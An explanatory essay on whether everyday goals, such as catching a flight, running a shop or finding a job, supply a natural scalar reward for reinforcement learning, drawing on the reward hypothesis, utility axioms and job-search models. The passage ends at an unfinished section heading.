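# Whether everyday tasks come with a natural scalar reward signal

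## What a reward signal is and what would make one natural

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward signal, which is higher if things went well and lower if they went badly. Training adjusts the program to make the total of these numbers over time as large as possible, so the method cannot run without a reward signal. Researchers have used reinforcement learning on board games, video games, robots and language models.

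People rarely describe what they want in numbers. A friend would know what to do if asked to "find me a job" or "get me to the airport in time", but a reinforcement learning program cannot start until someone has turned the request into a number for each step. Either the task already contains this number, the reward, and a researcher only has to find and connect it, or the researcher adds it. Which is right depends on the task and on what "contain" means.

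### The parts, with a robot that collects cans

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, illustrates the basic terms with an office robot that picks up empty drinks cans. The *agent* is the part of the robot that makes decisions, and everything else is the *environment*, including the robot's own motors. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, meaning whatever information matters for what comes next. Here the only two states are battery high and battery low. The agent then takes an *action*, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. One step later it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. Each can gives a reward of +1. If the battery dies during a search and a person has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. A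 *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, such as "search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low".

The best policy is not always the one that collects most in the next step, because searching on a low battery brings in cans now and risks a rescue. What training maximises is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, usually with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

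$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the target is the *expected* return, an average over possible outcomes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot finds a can, then nothing, then a can, and then needs a rescue. The return is 1 + 0 + 0.81 − 2.19, or −0.38. If the robot had recharged on the third step and found its second can on the fourth, the return would have been 1.73.

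Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a task never ends, and that it favours speed: with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, a robot in a maze gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it never gets better at escaping. The likely reason is that an escape after a thousand steps earns as much as one after ten, so the reward doesn't reflect the designer's wish for a quick escape.

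"Collect the empty cans" does not determine the reward for a rescue, which the textbook sets at −3, and changing that number can change what the robot should do. The textbook leaves the robot's probabilities as letters, but suppose a search on a high battery leaves it high half the time, a search on a low battery ends in a rescue one time in five, a completed search brings in one can on average, waiting brings in none, and γ is 0.9. The best action on a low battery is then to recharge if a rescue is −3 but to keep searching if it is −1, with the switch at about −1.5. The right value depends on how much the office staff mind fetching a stranded robot, and somebody has to ask them or guess.

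### Food, costs and conditions

The idea of reward reached computer science from two directions, one of which was the psychology of animal learning. Richard Sutton, interviewed in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), traces his own start in the field to that psychology, and recalls his amazement that artificial intelligence had no place for something as obvious as learning from reward and penalty. In animal experiments, the reward was a physical thing, typically food. When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a pellet, the experimenter has decided which action produces the pellet, but the rat's hunger makes it worth having, and no experimenter had to arrange that. The pellet is only given a number when a theorist writes one down to model what the rat does.

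The other direction was operations research, the mathematics of running operations such as warehouses and fleets. In the AIhub interview, Sutton singles out dynamic programming, a method for calculating the best policy without learning when the problem is fully known. The numbers in this tradition are often costs. Control engineers still minimise costs where reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards, and the two differ only by a minus sign. A cost is much closer to a ready-made number than a pellet is, since a firm already pays for fuel and storage in money. Even so, a warehouse model may need a cost for running out of stock, which requires someone to decide how much a disappointed customer costs the firm.

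Early AI planning did not use scalar rewards. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the goals of classical planning, a tradition it traces to 1959 work by Allen Newell and colleagues, as predicates on states of affairs. These are statements that are either true or false of a situation, such as "The red block is on the green block." The planning program looks for a sequence of actions that ends with the statement true, without grading plans on a scale. Such a goal can be converted into a reward of 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Murphy defines the reward this way in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, where the policy takes the desired end state as an input (for some robots, a picture of it). But this reward adds no information to the condition. A near miss and a disaster both receive 0, and if speed matters, someone still has to choose a discount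 factor.

### What the reward hypothesis claims

In 2004 Sutton proposed what is now called the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes "can be well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count it among three assumptions that have shaped the field. Its proponents Sutton and Barto sound less definite in their slides for *Reinforcement Learning*, where they ask whether a single number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

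A lot hangs on "can be well thought of". Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the phrase an exact meaning. They start with a goal in the form of preferences: this course of events is at least as good as that one. The hypothesis is true of the goal if there exists some reward function, with some way of discounting, whose return ranks every pair of policies as the preferences do. (Whether one exists depends on the preferences obeying certain axioms of consistency.)

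That is a claim that a suitable number exists, not that the goal comes with one. Similarly, any place on Earth can be described by a latitude and a longitude, but the coordinates aren't marked on the ground. Bowling and colleagues take the preferences as given and supply an algorithm that builds the reward from them, so the algorithm doesn't help someone who hasn't yet decided which outcomes are better. They also note that a "received" number could be one the agent can calculate from its own observations or one an outside observer has to supply. Their version of the hypothesis covers both.

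Abel and Ho go further and deny that the numbers mean anything by themselves. A reward of 7 has meaning only when it helps to rank one policy above another. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Adding a constant also leaves it unchanged in a discounted task that runs forever, but can alter it in a task that ends. For example, if a robot receives −1 for each step until it gets out of a maze, adding 2 to every step gives it a reward for staying inside. A task therefore has no single correct reward to discover. At most there is a family of rewards that rank behaviour in the same way, and the open issue is whether the task as stated determines that family.

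The reward hypothesis is easy to confuse with a later one, and a footnote in *Reward is enough* warns against doing so. In that paper, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), again including Sutton, propose that intelligence itself can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them, so perception, memory and social skill may all arise from one simple objective. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is a reply to that paper, and the argument over intelligence has continued separately from the one over the reward hypothesis.

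The difference matters here because it affects how much depends on the choice of reward. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards, in a rich enough world, would produce much the same abilities, so for their purposes the choice may hardly matter. It matters a great deal to someone who wants a clean kitchen and doesn't particularly want an intelligent robot. Silver and colleagues' second example is a kitchen robot that maximises a signal measuring cleanliness. In another footnote, they suggest that the signal might come from a human who inspects the kitchen now and then.

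### Who writes the number

Textbook diagrams draw the reward as an arrow from the environment to the agent. Sutton and Barto explain that anything the agent cannot change at will counts as outside it. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it, even when the circuitry that calculates it sits inside the robot's body. This convention doesn't settle whether the world or a designer creates the reward. In the same chapter, they say that the designer must set up rewards so that maximising them achieves what the designer wants. Murphy even draws one diagram in which the agent calculates its own reward by comparing its state with a goal, before reverting to the usual convention.

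Kory Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the field has neglected the question of where rewards come from, who designs them and how. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) calls this the Reward Problem and separates it from the RL Problem of maximising a given reward efficiently, which most research works on. He says that in nearly all research a human programs a function that turns the agent's observations and actions into rewards, which researchers can do because they also built the environments. But nobody programs the real world, and he argues that reinforcement learning will not work outside the laboratory if a person must first write the reward for each new environment or task.

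One of his examples is Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. People decided what counted as good and wrote it into the code, both in the original program and in the version researchers use now, even though the task looks like pure physics. They could have chosen a different reward. Sutton and Barto give two for the same task, either +1 for every step the pole stays up, or −1 when it falls and 0 otherwise, with discounting. Keeping the pole up as long as possible maximizes both.

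Mathewson responds to some objections he has heard, including that a good algorithm should work with any reward, so its designers needn't care where the reward comes from. He replies that the evidence for such algorithms comes only from rewards the experimenters chose. Another objection is that nobody asks researchers in supervised learning (which trains on examples labelled with the right answer) where their labels come from. He thinks people do ask them, and that they document their data better. He also lists alternatives to hand-coding a reward, such as inferring one from expert demonstrations or fitting one to people's rankings of behaviour. These methods save the programmer some effort, but they still start from human judgement.

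His essay is a position paper that offers cases rather than experiments. It is persuasive about research environments, where he says he knows of no reward that didn't come from human judgement and invites corrections. It is less persuasive about numbers that exist before anyone builds a learning program. For example, an online advertising system can use the number of clicks as its reward, which Murphy gives as a standard application. Humans do the clicking, so the reward still "comes from humans" in a sense, but no one had to invent a scale for it. Someone still has to decide that clicks are worth pursuing, which is less work than writing a reward from scratch but not obviously safer.

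### Three questions to put to a task

"Is the reward natural?" therefore runs several things together. It is better to ask separately:

1. Does the world supply a signal? That is, do the rules of the activity, or its ordinary workings, already produce a number, like a game score or a wage?
2. Does the goal as stated fix the numbers, at least closely enough to settle which behaviour is better?
3. Could some reward, whoever writes it, rank behaviours as the person wants?

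The reward hypothesis is about the third question only. A yes there is compatible with a no to both of the others.

Suppose a thermostat's owner wants the room at 20 degrees. The temperature is a number, but it is not a reward, because higher is not always better. In the AIhub interview, Sutton makes a related point about a furnace. Holding a quantity steady means driving an error to zero, which he calls in one way the opposite of maximising. The error could still be used as a penalty, but there are several ways to do so, and they can rank outcomes differently. Suppose one evening is one degree too cold for two hours, and another is two degrees too cold for one hour. With a penalty of 1 per degree per hour, the evenings tie at −2. If the error is squared first, the first evening wins, −2 to −4. With a flat penalty of 1 for every hour that is noticeably off, the second wins, −1 to −2. A steady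 20 is perfect under all three penalties, so the choice matters only when the boiler can't keep up, and "keep it at 20" doesn't specify which penalty to use then. The third question still gets an easy yes, because the people in the house can say which evening they would rather sit through, and the owner can pick the formula that agrees.

A shop's takings, by contrast, are about as close to a supplied reward as ordinary life gets, because the till produces a number every day, more is better, and the days add up. If the owner's goal really is to take as much money as possible this year, the goal also determines the reward values. But most owners want something else. A program that maximised takings could reach a monthly record by selling everything below cost, and the owner would be furious. Profit is a better reward, and it can be calculated by subtracting the costs on the invoices from the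 takings. If the owner also wants her regulars to keep coming, a reward could probably reflect that too, but she would first have to decide how much of this month's profit she would give up for it, which the till doesn't record.

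## How catching a flight becomes a number

A traveller who wants to be on the 10:40 flight looks like an easier case than the shop owner with her regulars, because the gate scanner records whether she boards. The obvious reward is 1 for boarding and 0 otherwise. Many benchmarks for goal-conditioned reinforcement learning score success this way, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*.

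Without discounting, the expected return under this reward is the probability of boarding, so any increase in that probability is an improvement, however small the gain and however long the wait. Suppose that reaching the airport two hours early leaves about one chance in 3,000 of missing the plane, and that a third hour cuts this to one in 160,000. Under this reward, the third hour is worthwhile, and so is a night in the terminal if it lowers the risk any further. A discount factor doesn't change this. It would have encouraged the maze robot to hurry, because a faster escape brings the reward forward. But the plane leaves at 10:40 however early the traveller sets off, so discounting shrinks the reward for every successful plan by the same factor.

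The other common convention penalizes time. In Zhang's own analysis, each step before the goal gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 0. These are the earlier rewards with 1 subtracted from each, and subtracting a constant can change the ranking of policies in a task that ends, as a trip to the airport does. Suppose the traveller gets up at 7:00 and loses 1 for every minute after that, and the episode stops when she boards, the gate closes, or she cancels the trip. Boarding at 10:15 gives a return of −195 and cancelling at 7:01 gives −1, so the best policy is to cancel immediately.

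Removing the option to cancel isn't enough to fix this. If the gate closes at 10:20, staying in bed until then and missing the plane gives a reward of −200, only 5 lower than boarding at 10:15. The designer has to add a penalty for missing the plane and decide how large it should be. The time penalty should also apply only to waiting, because a minute in bed isn't as bad as a minute at the gate.

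### What a missed plane costs

Let $t$ be the spare minutes the traveller allows, beyond what the journey takes on a perfect day. Each spare minute costs 1. Let $M$ be the cost of missing the plane in the same unit, so that $M = 300$ means she minds a missed plane as much as 300 minutes of waiting. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that her chance of missing it is $e^{-t/15}$. With no spare time she is certain to miss the plane, and every extra 15 minutes divides the risk by about 2.7. Her expected cost is

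$$C(t) = t + M e^{-t/15}$$

One more spare minute costs 1 and saves about $(M/15)\,e^{-t/15}$. The saving shrinks as $t$ grows, so she should keep adding minutes until it has fallen to 1:

$$\frac{M}{15}\, e^{-t/15} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = 15 \ln\frac{M}{15}$$

At that point her chance of missing the plane is $15/M$.

| Cost of missing the plane (M) | Best spare time (t) | Chance of missing it |
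|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 21 minutes | 25% |
| 300 minutes | 45 minutes | 5% |
| 1,500 minutes | 69 minutes | 1% |
| 15,000 minutes | 104 minutes | 0.1% |

The reward given only for boarding put no penalty on waiting, which is equivalent to setting $M$ to infinity. The scheme that penalized each minute but not leaving is equivalent to setting $M$ to zero.

An app could estimate the 15, which describes traffic and security queues, from records of past journeys. It couldn't get $M$ from those records, because $M$ measures how much this traveller minds missing this plane. The instruction "Be on the 10:40 flight" doesn't specify $M$ either, so two people who give it may need to leave home 24 minutes apart.

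Sometimes $M$ can nearly be read off the timetable. If the only harm in missing the plane is the wait for the next one, $M$ is the length of that wait in minutes: 300 if the next plane leaves five hours later, or 1,500 if it leaves 25 hours later. Usually, though, missing the plane also means buying a new ticket or missing an event such as a wedding.

Because of the logarithm, doubling $M$ adds only about ten minutes, so a wrong guess does less damage than one might expect. On this risk curve, guessing too low does more damage than guessing too high, so a designer who has to guess should guess high. If $M$ is really 1,500 and the designer writes 300, the traveller's expected cost is 120 when it could have been 84. If $M$ is really 300 and the designer writes 1,500, it is 72 when it could have been 60.

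Economists have a saying, "If you never miss a plane, you're spending too much time at the airport" (Econlib, 2010). It is usually credited to George Stigler, but that is doubtful. Barry Popik's *If you've never missed a plane*, a history of the saying, cites a 1999 recollection by the economist Jacob Frenkel, who credits Robert Lucas, a former colleague at Chicago. On hearing that Frenkel had never missed a plane, Lucas told him he must be wasting a lot of time at airports. Popik thinks the saying probably started with Lucas, though others have credited Robert Hall and Joseph Stiglitz. Smithsonian magazine's *If You've Never Missed a Flight, You're Probably Wasting Your Time* credits Stigler, and notes that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg has since worked through the argument in a book.

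The formula mostly supports the saying that people who never miss a flight are too cautious, since the best risk is $15/M$, which is above zero for any finite $M$. But never having missed a flight is weak evidence of too much caution. Someone who accepts a 5% risk on each of 40 flights has a 13% chance of missing none of them, and someone who accepts a 1% risk has a 67% chance. So the saying suits people who fly often and for whom a missed flight is merely annoying.

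The blog Computational Complexity (2015) objects that missing a flight is selfish, because people are often waiting at the other end. The blogger has seen travellers miss PhD defences because they wouldn't set out half an hour earlier. By the formula, leaving that half hour earlier is right for someone whose $M$ is about 2,200 minutes rather than 300. That is about 37 hours of waiting, which doesn't seem excessive when a student's examination and a committee's afternoon are at stake. The objection concerns whose losses $M$ should include, which neither the arithmetic nor the traveller's stated goal settles.

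### When a number like M has to exist

The traveller might protest that she has never thought of a missed plane as so many minutes. She doesn't need to have done so. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four conditions, or axioms, then there are numbers whose expected value ranks all the gambles as she does. These numbers are her utility function. Bowling and colleagues start from the same four axioms, and each of them asks something fairly concrete of the traveller:

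- *Completeness.* Given any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. This includes awkward pairs, such as catching the plane and missing it to help a stranger who has collapsed. Indifference counts as an answer but having no view does not, and philosophers dispute whether people always have one.
- *Transitivity.* If she would rather take the train than a taxi, and a taxi than the bus, she would rather take the train than the bus.
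- *Independence.* Suppose she prefers the taxi to the train, and then hears that there is one chance in three that the airport is shut, in which case she will stay at home. She should still prefer the taxi, because her choice only matters if the airport is open.
- *Continuity.* Catching the plane with no wait is best, catching it after a three-hour wait is worse, and missing it is worst. Some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good to her as the three-hour wait.

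Continuity lets us measure $M$. We give the traveller a choice between a guaranteed three-hour wait and no wait with some risk of missing the plane, and raise the risk until she has no preference. If that happens at 12%, then 180 minutes of waiting is as bad as a 12% chance of missing the plane, and $M$ is 1,500 (assuming she minds every minute equally). *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) builds a whole utility function this way, giving the best outcome 1, the worst 0, and everything in between a value set by the break-even gambles. The three-hour wait would get 0.88. That number comes from the traveller's answers and couldn't be found by studying the airport.

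Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed that multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves the ranking of gambles unchanged. No other change is guaranteed to do so. The unit and the zero are therefore arbitrary, so the traveller can count in minutes, hours or pounds, and can score a missed plane as −1,500 or a caught one as +1,500. But on every permitted scale, the three-hour wait lies 12% of the way down from the best outcome to the worst, and $M$ is the same multiple of a minute's wait, because her preferences determine both.

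Bowling and colleagues consider the worry that a single number can't represent several aims at once. Their example is a driverless taxi that runs between an airport and a university and has to balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If the owner's preferences satisfy the axioms, one number is enough, but finding the weights still requires asking the owner which gambles they prefer.

Psychologists have shown many times that people break these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that what a person wants is separate from how she pursues it. This seems fair, since someone who is always late may have preferences about flights that satisfy the axioms, but bad morning habits. The reply works less well when the goal itself, as stated, breaks the axioms. Travellers often state goals like this one: "Keep my risk of missing the plane to 1% at most, and otherwise waste as little time as possible."

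In the formula, a 1% limit on the chance of missing the plane gives 69 spare minutes, the same as an $M$ of 1,500, so the limit looks like another way of stating $M$. But if roadworks change the chance of missing the plane to $e^{-t/30}$, the traveller with the 1% limit needs 138 spare minutes, while the traveller with an $M$ of 1,500 allows 117 and accepts a 2% risk. Keeping the second traveller's risk at 1% would mean raising her $M$ to 3,000, although she doesn't mind missing the plane any more than she did before.

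Bowling and colleagues show with a small abstract example that limits like this can violate independence, and the same can happen at the airport. In normal traffic, a margin of 59 minutes carries a 2% risk, over the traveller's 1% limit, so she prefers 69 minutes. Then she hears that her flight has an even chance of a long delay, in which case she can't miss it. This halves the risk of the 59-minute plan to 1%, which is within the limit, so she switches to it because it wastes less time. Yet the two plans differ only if there is no delay, and in that case she prefers 69 minutes. On noticing this, she may decide that she never meant the 1% literally. If she did mean it, perhaps because her employer insists on it, no utility function represents her goal.

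### From whole trips to single steps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities apply to whole trips, while a reinforcement learning program needs a reward at every step. Setting each reward to the change in the utility of the traveller's trip so far always works, because the rewards then add up to the utility of the whole trip. But each reward can depend on everything that has happened since she got up, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a program with limited memory, or a person watching, might not be able to calculate it. Researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action, and the four axioms don't guarantee one.

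Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let $A$ and $B$ be two ways the rest of a trip could go, let $x$ be a single step, and write $x \cdot A$ for the step followed by $A$. The axiom requires each step to have a number $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every $A$ and $B$, the traveller is indifferent between two gambles:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\, B \;\;\sim\;\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(x)}\,(x \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(x)}{1+\gamma(x)}\, A$$

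The fractions are probabilities and the symbol in the middle stands for indifference. It is easier to read in terms of her utilities $u$:

$$u(x \cdot A) - u(x \cdot B) = \gamma(x)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

So adding the same step before two futures can shrink the difference between them, but only by the same factor for every pair, and it cannot reverse their order.

When $\gamma(x) = 1$, both gambles are even. Let $x$ be a twenty-minute queue, $A$ a morning on which she catches the plane, and $B$ a morning on which she misses it. $A$ and $B$ already include the outcome, so the queue doesn't cause her to miss the plane. A coin flip determines which morning she gets. If $\gamma(x) = 1$, she must be indifferent to whether the queue comes on the good morning or the bad one. If she would rather queue on the morning she misses the plane, because that morning is already ruined, her $\gamma(x)$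 is below 1. The axiom permits this, provided the same factor works for every other pair of futures.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there is a Markov reward $r$ with

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + \gamma(x)\,u(h)$$

where $h$ is whatever follows the step and an empty trip has utility 0. The discount factor here comes out of the traveller's preferences, so the designer doesn't get to choose it for convenience, and it may differ from step to step. The theorem leaves only the scale of the rewards free. A constant added to every step could change the ranking, as it did when cancelling at 7:01 became the best policy.

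### The car in the airport car park

Some ordinary instructions violate the fifth axiom. Suppose the traveller is coming back the same evening and says, "Drive both ways or take the train both ways, I don't mind which." She doesn't want to mix the two, because driving out and taking the train home would leave her car at the airport, and taking the train out and driving home would mean hiring a car.

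Let the reward see only the current leg. The designer then has four numbers to choose: $a_D$ and $a_T$ for driving and taking the train on the way out, and $b_D$ and $b_T$ for the way back. The four plans have these returns:

| Way out | Way back | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | Drive | $a_D + b_D$ |
| Train | Train | $a_T + b_T$ |
| Drive | Train | $a_D + b_T$ |
| Train | Drive | $a_T + b_D$ |

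The two plans she wants have a combined return of $a_D + a_T + b_D + b_T$, and so do the two she doesn't want. The plans she wants therefore can't both beat both of the others, and if they tie for best, all four tie. Discounting multiplies $b_D$ and $b_T$ by the same factor, so the combined returns stay equal. Penalising the drive home to stop her hiring a car would lower the return of the plan to drive both ways by the same amount.

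The problem relabels an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). The original has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it takes a different action in each state. In another of the paper's examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever that is. The paper considers three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole courses of events. The rankings may leave some pairs uncompared. The paper proves that, for each of the three, some task in some environment can't be captured by any Markov reward.

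Whether a reward can capture the task depends partly on whether the traveller needs all acceptable plans to rank equally. Suppose she only asks to go by car at least once, which makes three plans acceptable. No reward can make all three tie and also rank the train-only plan below them, for the same reason as before. But a reward of 1 for each leg by car gives the three plans returns of 2, 1 and 1, and gives the train-only plan 0. This reward works if she can accept an unequal ranking among the acceptable plans. Even with unequal rankings allowed, no reward works for "drive both ways or take the train both ways".

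One of their other counterexamples seems much less troubling. It concerns what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. For example, a traveller might always drive but still care which train they would catch if they didn't. No reward can favour one choice of train over another, because the actual trips are identical. Bowling and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming that policies with the same results are equally good, and a traveller seems to lose nothing by accepting this.

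Abel and colleagues tested how common these failures are by generating random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They checked 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies grew less alike. The failures therefore aren't confined to a few contrived puzzles, but since people don't choose their goals at random, the results don't show how often people's goals lack a suitable reward.

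Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. The designer has to supply a full model of the environment and say which behaviour is acceptable or better. One test used a standard exercise, a small grid with a goal square and a fire square, on which the agent slips sideways about a third of the time. The usual reward is +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. They chose two very cautious policies as the acceptable ones and used the algorithm to produce a reward for them. A standard learning program trained on this reward soon settled on one of the two. When trained on the usual reward, it learned a slightly different policy, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The usual reward has the same problem as $M$, since "reach the goal and stay out of the fire" doesn't specify that the fire is exactly as bad as the goal is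 good.

They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that suits all of them, much as the 1% limit needed different values of $M$ in normal traffic and during the roadworks.

A good reply to the car example is that the car's location belongs in the state. If the state on the way back includes whether the car is at the airport, the reward can be 1 for driving home when it is, 1 for taking the train when it isn't, and 0 otherwise. The two plans she wants then earn 1 and the other two earn 0. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, a shorter version of the paper, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest using the algorithm to detect such omissions, since if it finds no reward, the description of the state may be missing something the task depends on.

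The fifth axiom shows why the repair works. After driving out, the traveller prefers to drive home, but after taking the train out, she prefers to take the train home. Her ranking of the same two futures therefore depends on the step before them, which is impossible under any $\gamma(x)$. Once the car's location is included, driving home in her own car and driving home in a hired one are different futures, so the conflict disappears.

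Bowling and colleagues treat a dislike of variability in the same way. In their example, the agent first receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty for variability is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward. A commuter with this preference would catch the slow bus after a fast train to get home at the usual time, so the state has to include how long the first leg took. Abel and Ho mention later work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025), who add a running total to the decision problem so that it can express goals such as keeping a total within a given range.

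This is a convincing answer to the car example, because any sensible description of the trip would include where the car is. It is weaker as a general defence of reward. A designer can always add more of the past to the state, and if the state includes the entire past, any preferences that satisfy the first four axioms have a suitable reward. But even a trip of 20 legs, each by car or train, has more than a million possible pasts, and a learning program would hardly ever meet the same one twice. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of pasts as one reason for concentrating on Markov rewards. In practice the designer has to know which part of the past matters, and the traveller's instruction contained only a hint of that.

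### Weaker conditions and a multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh ask how much structure a reward needs under weaker and stronger conditions on preferences. Their weakest addition to the four axioms is *memorylessness*: how the traveller ranks the futures open to her from a given state must not depend on how she got there. They prove that this gives a utility of the form

$$u(x \cdot h) = r(x) + m(x)\,u(h)$$

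Each step now has two numbers, a reward $r(x)$ and a positive *reward multiplier* $m(x)$, which scales the rewards of all later steps. The multiplier plays the same role as the discount in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, except that their discount can't exceed 1. They show that without this limit, their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness, given the other four.

A multiplier above 1 can make sense. Suppose the traveller picks up three colleagues on the way to the airport. Each minute of waiting then wastes four people's time, and a missed plane strands all four. If she counts everyone equally, the multiplier for the pick-up is 4. It doesn't change her best margin after the pick-up, because waiting and missing the plane both become four times as bad. But it changes what is worth doing beforehand. For example, getting up half an hour earlier to borrow a more reliable car might be worthwhile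 only if she is taking her colleagues. A plain sum of rewards could capture this only if the state included the number of people in the car.

*Additivity* is a stronger condition. Roughly, it lets her plan each part of the trip separately and ignore the parts that are already fixed. It forces every multiplier to be 1, so utility is an ordinary sum of rewards, as in the calculation with $M$. *Path-obliviousness* is stronger still. Only the starting and final states matter, so the utility of a trip is the value of its final state minus the value of its starting state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example, in contrast to gymnastics and figure skating, where judges score the whole performance. "Be on the 10:40 flight", read literally, is path-oblivious, with a value of 1 for being on the plane and 0 for being anywhere else. Under that reading, spending the night on the terminal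 floor is as good as any other way of catching the plane.

The multiplier doesn't help with the car. The traveller's ranking of the two ways home reverses depending on whether they drove out or took the train, and multiplying by a positive number can't reverse a ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest the same remedy for such cases: including more of the past in the state.

They also describe a goal for which a reward is always available. If someone wants one particular policy, the designer can give +1 for every action that follows it and −1 for every other action. For the traveller, this could mean a reward for getting up at 7:00, another for catching the 7:50 bus, and so on. This reward is Markov and ranks the itinerary first. But whoever wrote the itinerary has already decided when she should leave home, which is what she wanted the program to work out.

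## Finding a job when pay is not all that matters

Every job offer comes with a salary, whereas the traveller had no number to look up for how bad it would be to miss a plane. A salary, like the shop's takings, is already a number that could serve as a reward. Looking for work is therefore a good candidate for an everyday task with a natural scalar reward, if there are any.

### The wage as a reward

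Economists have modelled the task this way for over fifty years. McCall (1970), in *Economics of Information and Job Search*, considers an unemployed worker who knows the range of wages her skills can command. She sees one random offer per period and either accepts it or keeps looking. QuantEcon's *Job Search I*, part of an online economics course, sets out a version with discounting. If she accepts an offer, she earns that wage every period for ever. If she refuses, she gets an unemployment benefit for that period and sees a new offer in the next. She maximises her expected discounted income, so this is a reinforcement learning problem with income as the reward.

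Accepting is worth $w + \gamma w + \gamma^2 w + \dots = w/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is worth some amount $h$, which is the same whatever she refuses, because the next offer doesn't depend on this one. So there is a wage $\bar w$ at which she is indifferent, with $\bar w/(1-\gamma) = h$. Economists call it the *reservation wage*. She accepts anything above it and refuses anything below. To find it, note that next period she will again take the better of the new offer and refusing:

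$$h = c + \gamma\, E\!\left[\max\!\left(\tfrac{w}{1-\gamma},\, h\right)\right]$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives an equation in wages alone:

$$\bar w = (1-\gamma)\,c + \gamma\, E[\max(w, \bar w)]$$

Suppose offers are uniform between 0 and 1, there is no benefit, and γ is 0.9. The next offer falls below $\bar w$ with probability $\bar w$, and then she is left with $\bar w$. Otherwise the offer averages $(1+\bar w)/2$. The expected maximum is therefore $\bar w^2 + (1-\bar w^2)/2$, or $(1+\bar w^2)/2$, and

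$$\bar w = 0.45\,(1+\bar w^2) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \bar w = \frac{1-\sqrt{0.19}}{0.9} \approx 0.63$$

She refuses nearly two offers in three, sees 2.7 offers on average, and ends up with an average wage of 0.81.

*Labor Market Search* (2014), a set of lecture notes, writes the same condition in a form that explains the 0.63. If she refuses an offer of 0.63, she gives up 0.63 now but has a 37% chance of a better offer next period, which would be better by 0.19 on average. Her expected gain is therefore 0.07 in every later period. With γ at 0.9, all later periods together count nine times as much as the present one, so the total expected gain is also 0.63.

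McCall's own basic model has no discounting. Each offer costs a fixed amount to generate, and $x$ is the value of the whole job. She should set her threshold $\varepsilon$ where the cost of one more offer equals the expected improvement from it:

$$\text{cost} = \int_{\varepsilon}^{\infty} (x-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the probability density of offers. For uniform offers the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^2/2$, so a cost of 0.07 per offer also gives a threshold of about 0.63.

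The threshold depends on her circumstances. A benefit of 0.3 raises the discounted threshold to 0.70, and a γ of 0.99 raises it to 0.87. But a designer could look up most of these inputs, finding the pay distribution in surveys and $c$ at the benefits office. If she can save and borrow freely at one interest rate, that rate determines the discount factor. So for someone who only wants to earn as much as possible, the reward signal comes from the world, with numbers determined by that goal. The economist Robert Lucas also thought the model was lifelike. QuantEcon quotes his remark that questioning its worker is "like having a conversation with an out-of-work friend".

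McCall was more careful about what $x$ means, remarking in a footnote that a job offer has several characteristics and that he assumes these "have been converted into utility equivalents". In another footnote, he warns that money alone is probably an inadequate guide to the decision. So even in the founding paper, $x$ is a wage only for someone who cares about nothing else. For everyone else, somebody has to convert the offer's characteristics into utility before using the model.

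### Two offers on the table

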